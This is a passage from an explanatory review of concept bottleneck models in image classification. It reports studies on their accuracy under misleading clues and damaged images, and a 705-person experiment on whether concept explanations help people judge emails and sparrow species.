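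KnoBo is still far from reliable when the clue reverses. Its 58.8% accuracy is only 8.8 percentage points better than guessing, and its accuracy on X-rays was only 38.8% when the misleading clue was the patient's age. A concept score can depend on the hospital or the patient's age if its detector learned to use them.

Concept layers gave no such protection against damaged images. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) added noise, blur, fog, missing pixels and similar faults to test images, then compared a linear probe with three concept models on the same version of CLIP. One of these, DCBM, takes its concepts from groups of similar image segments. The table shows accuracy on clean images and average accuracy over ten types of moderate damage.

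| Model | ImageNet: clean | Damaged | Birds: clean | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | 81.4% | 59.1% |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5% | 53.2% | 75.1% | 39.7% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0% | 49.7% | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 75.8% | 35.1% |

The probe is the most accurate in every column. Damage hardly changes the gap between the label-free model and the probe on ImageNet, but widens it from 6 points to 19 on birds. Under the most severe damage, the highest-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet pictures and 89% to 100% of bird pictures, depending on the model. Some of these changes may be harmless, since a list of 4,589 concepts probably contains near-synonyms. But the models were also much less accurate, and they still produced normal-looking explanations.

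DCBM is especially sensitive to missing pixels because its concept scores vary little. For one photograph of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the score of the top concept from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The final layer measures each score in units of its usual spread, which is about 0.00003 for this concept, so the score fell from 4.4 units above average to 1.6. The model then identified the bird as an egret.

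The researchers partly repaired the models by removing the concepts whose scores changed most when the images were damaged and retraining the final layer. This raised accuracy on damaged images by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on birds. Removing the same number of random concepts never helped.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether bottlenecks make models more robust. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, attribute this to the studies disturbing different things. They compared a standard classifier with a concept model on the same backbone, using an image generator that could either make small continuous changes to a picture or switch named attributes on and off. On birds, the concept model changed its answer more often than the standard classifier under both kinds of change when the changes were random, but only one of the differences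 was statistically significant. When the changes were chosen to cause errors, the concept model was more robust to continuous changes but less robust to attribute changes. All the test images came from a generator, so the results may differ for real photographs.

### Do people decide better?

A less accurate model could still lead to better decisions if people can spot its mistakes. Most user studies have examined whether concept explanations are clear or informative, not whether people decide better with them. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on decisions with 705 participants across two experiments.

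In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" that are partly a matter of opinion. In the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow, using visible features such as a striped chest. Each participant classified ten items without feedback. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The first got no help, the second saw the model's label, the third saw the label and six concepts marked as detected or not, and the fourth saw the same display but could change the concepts and see a new label. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of every ten.

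| Help given | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

In both experiments, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the model's label. Seeing concepts also had only a small benefit over always accepting that label, which would have been right 80% of the time.

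Seeing the concepts sometimes helped people reject the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong about an email, participants who could see its concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. On sparrows, seeing concepts helped most clearly when the model was right, perhaps because the concepts gave people a reason to accept a correct label for an unfamiliar bird.

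In the sparrow experiment, people changed 33% of wrongly detected concepts but only 5% of correct ones. They identified 88% of the birds correctly when they changed at least one concept, and 79% when they changed none. For emails, where the concepts were vaguer, changing them did not improve accuracy.

About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone, though only just (p = 0.049). This comparison is weaker than the randomised one because people who choose to interact may already be more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, since excluding participants who never changed a concept made no difference in the email task. But that task also had vaguer concepts, so comparing the two experiments can't separate the effects of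 interaction and motivation.

Changing concepts did not raise people's overall trust in the model. In both experiments, people who changed concepts were less inclined than people who saw only the label to agree that the model could outperform a novice. This may be a sensible reaction to seeing the model's mistakes.

The sparrow experiment was also easier than most real uses would be. The researchers chose photographs in which all six features were clearly visible and checked the concept labels by hand. Choosing among 200 species would take far more than six concepts, and the experiments don't show whether people would still find the wrong ones among so many.
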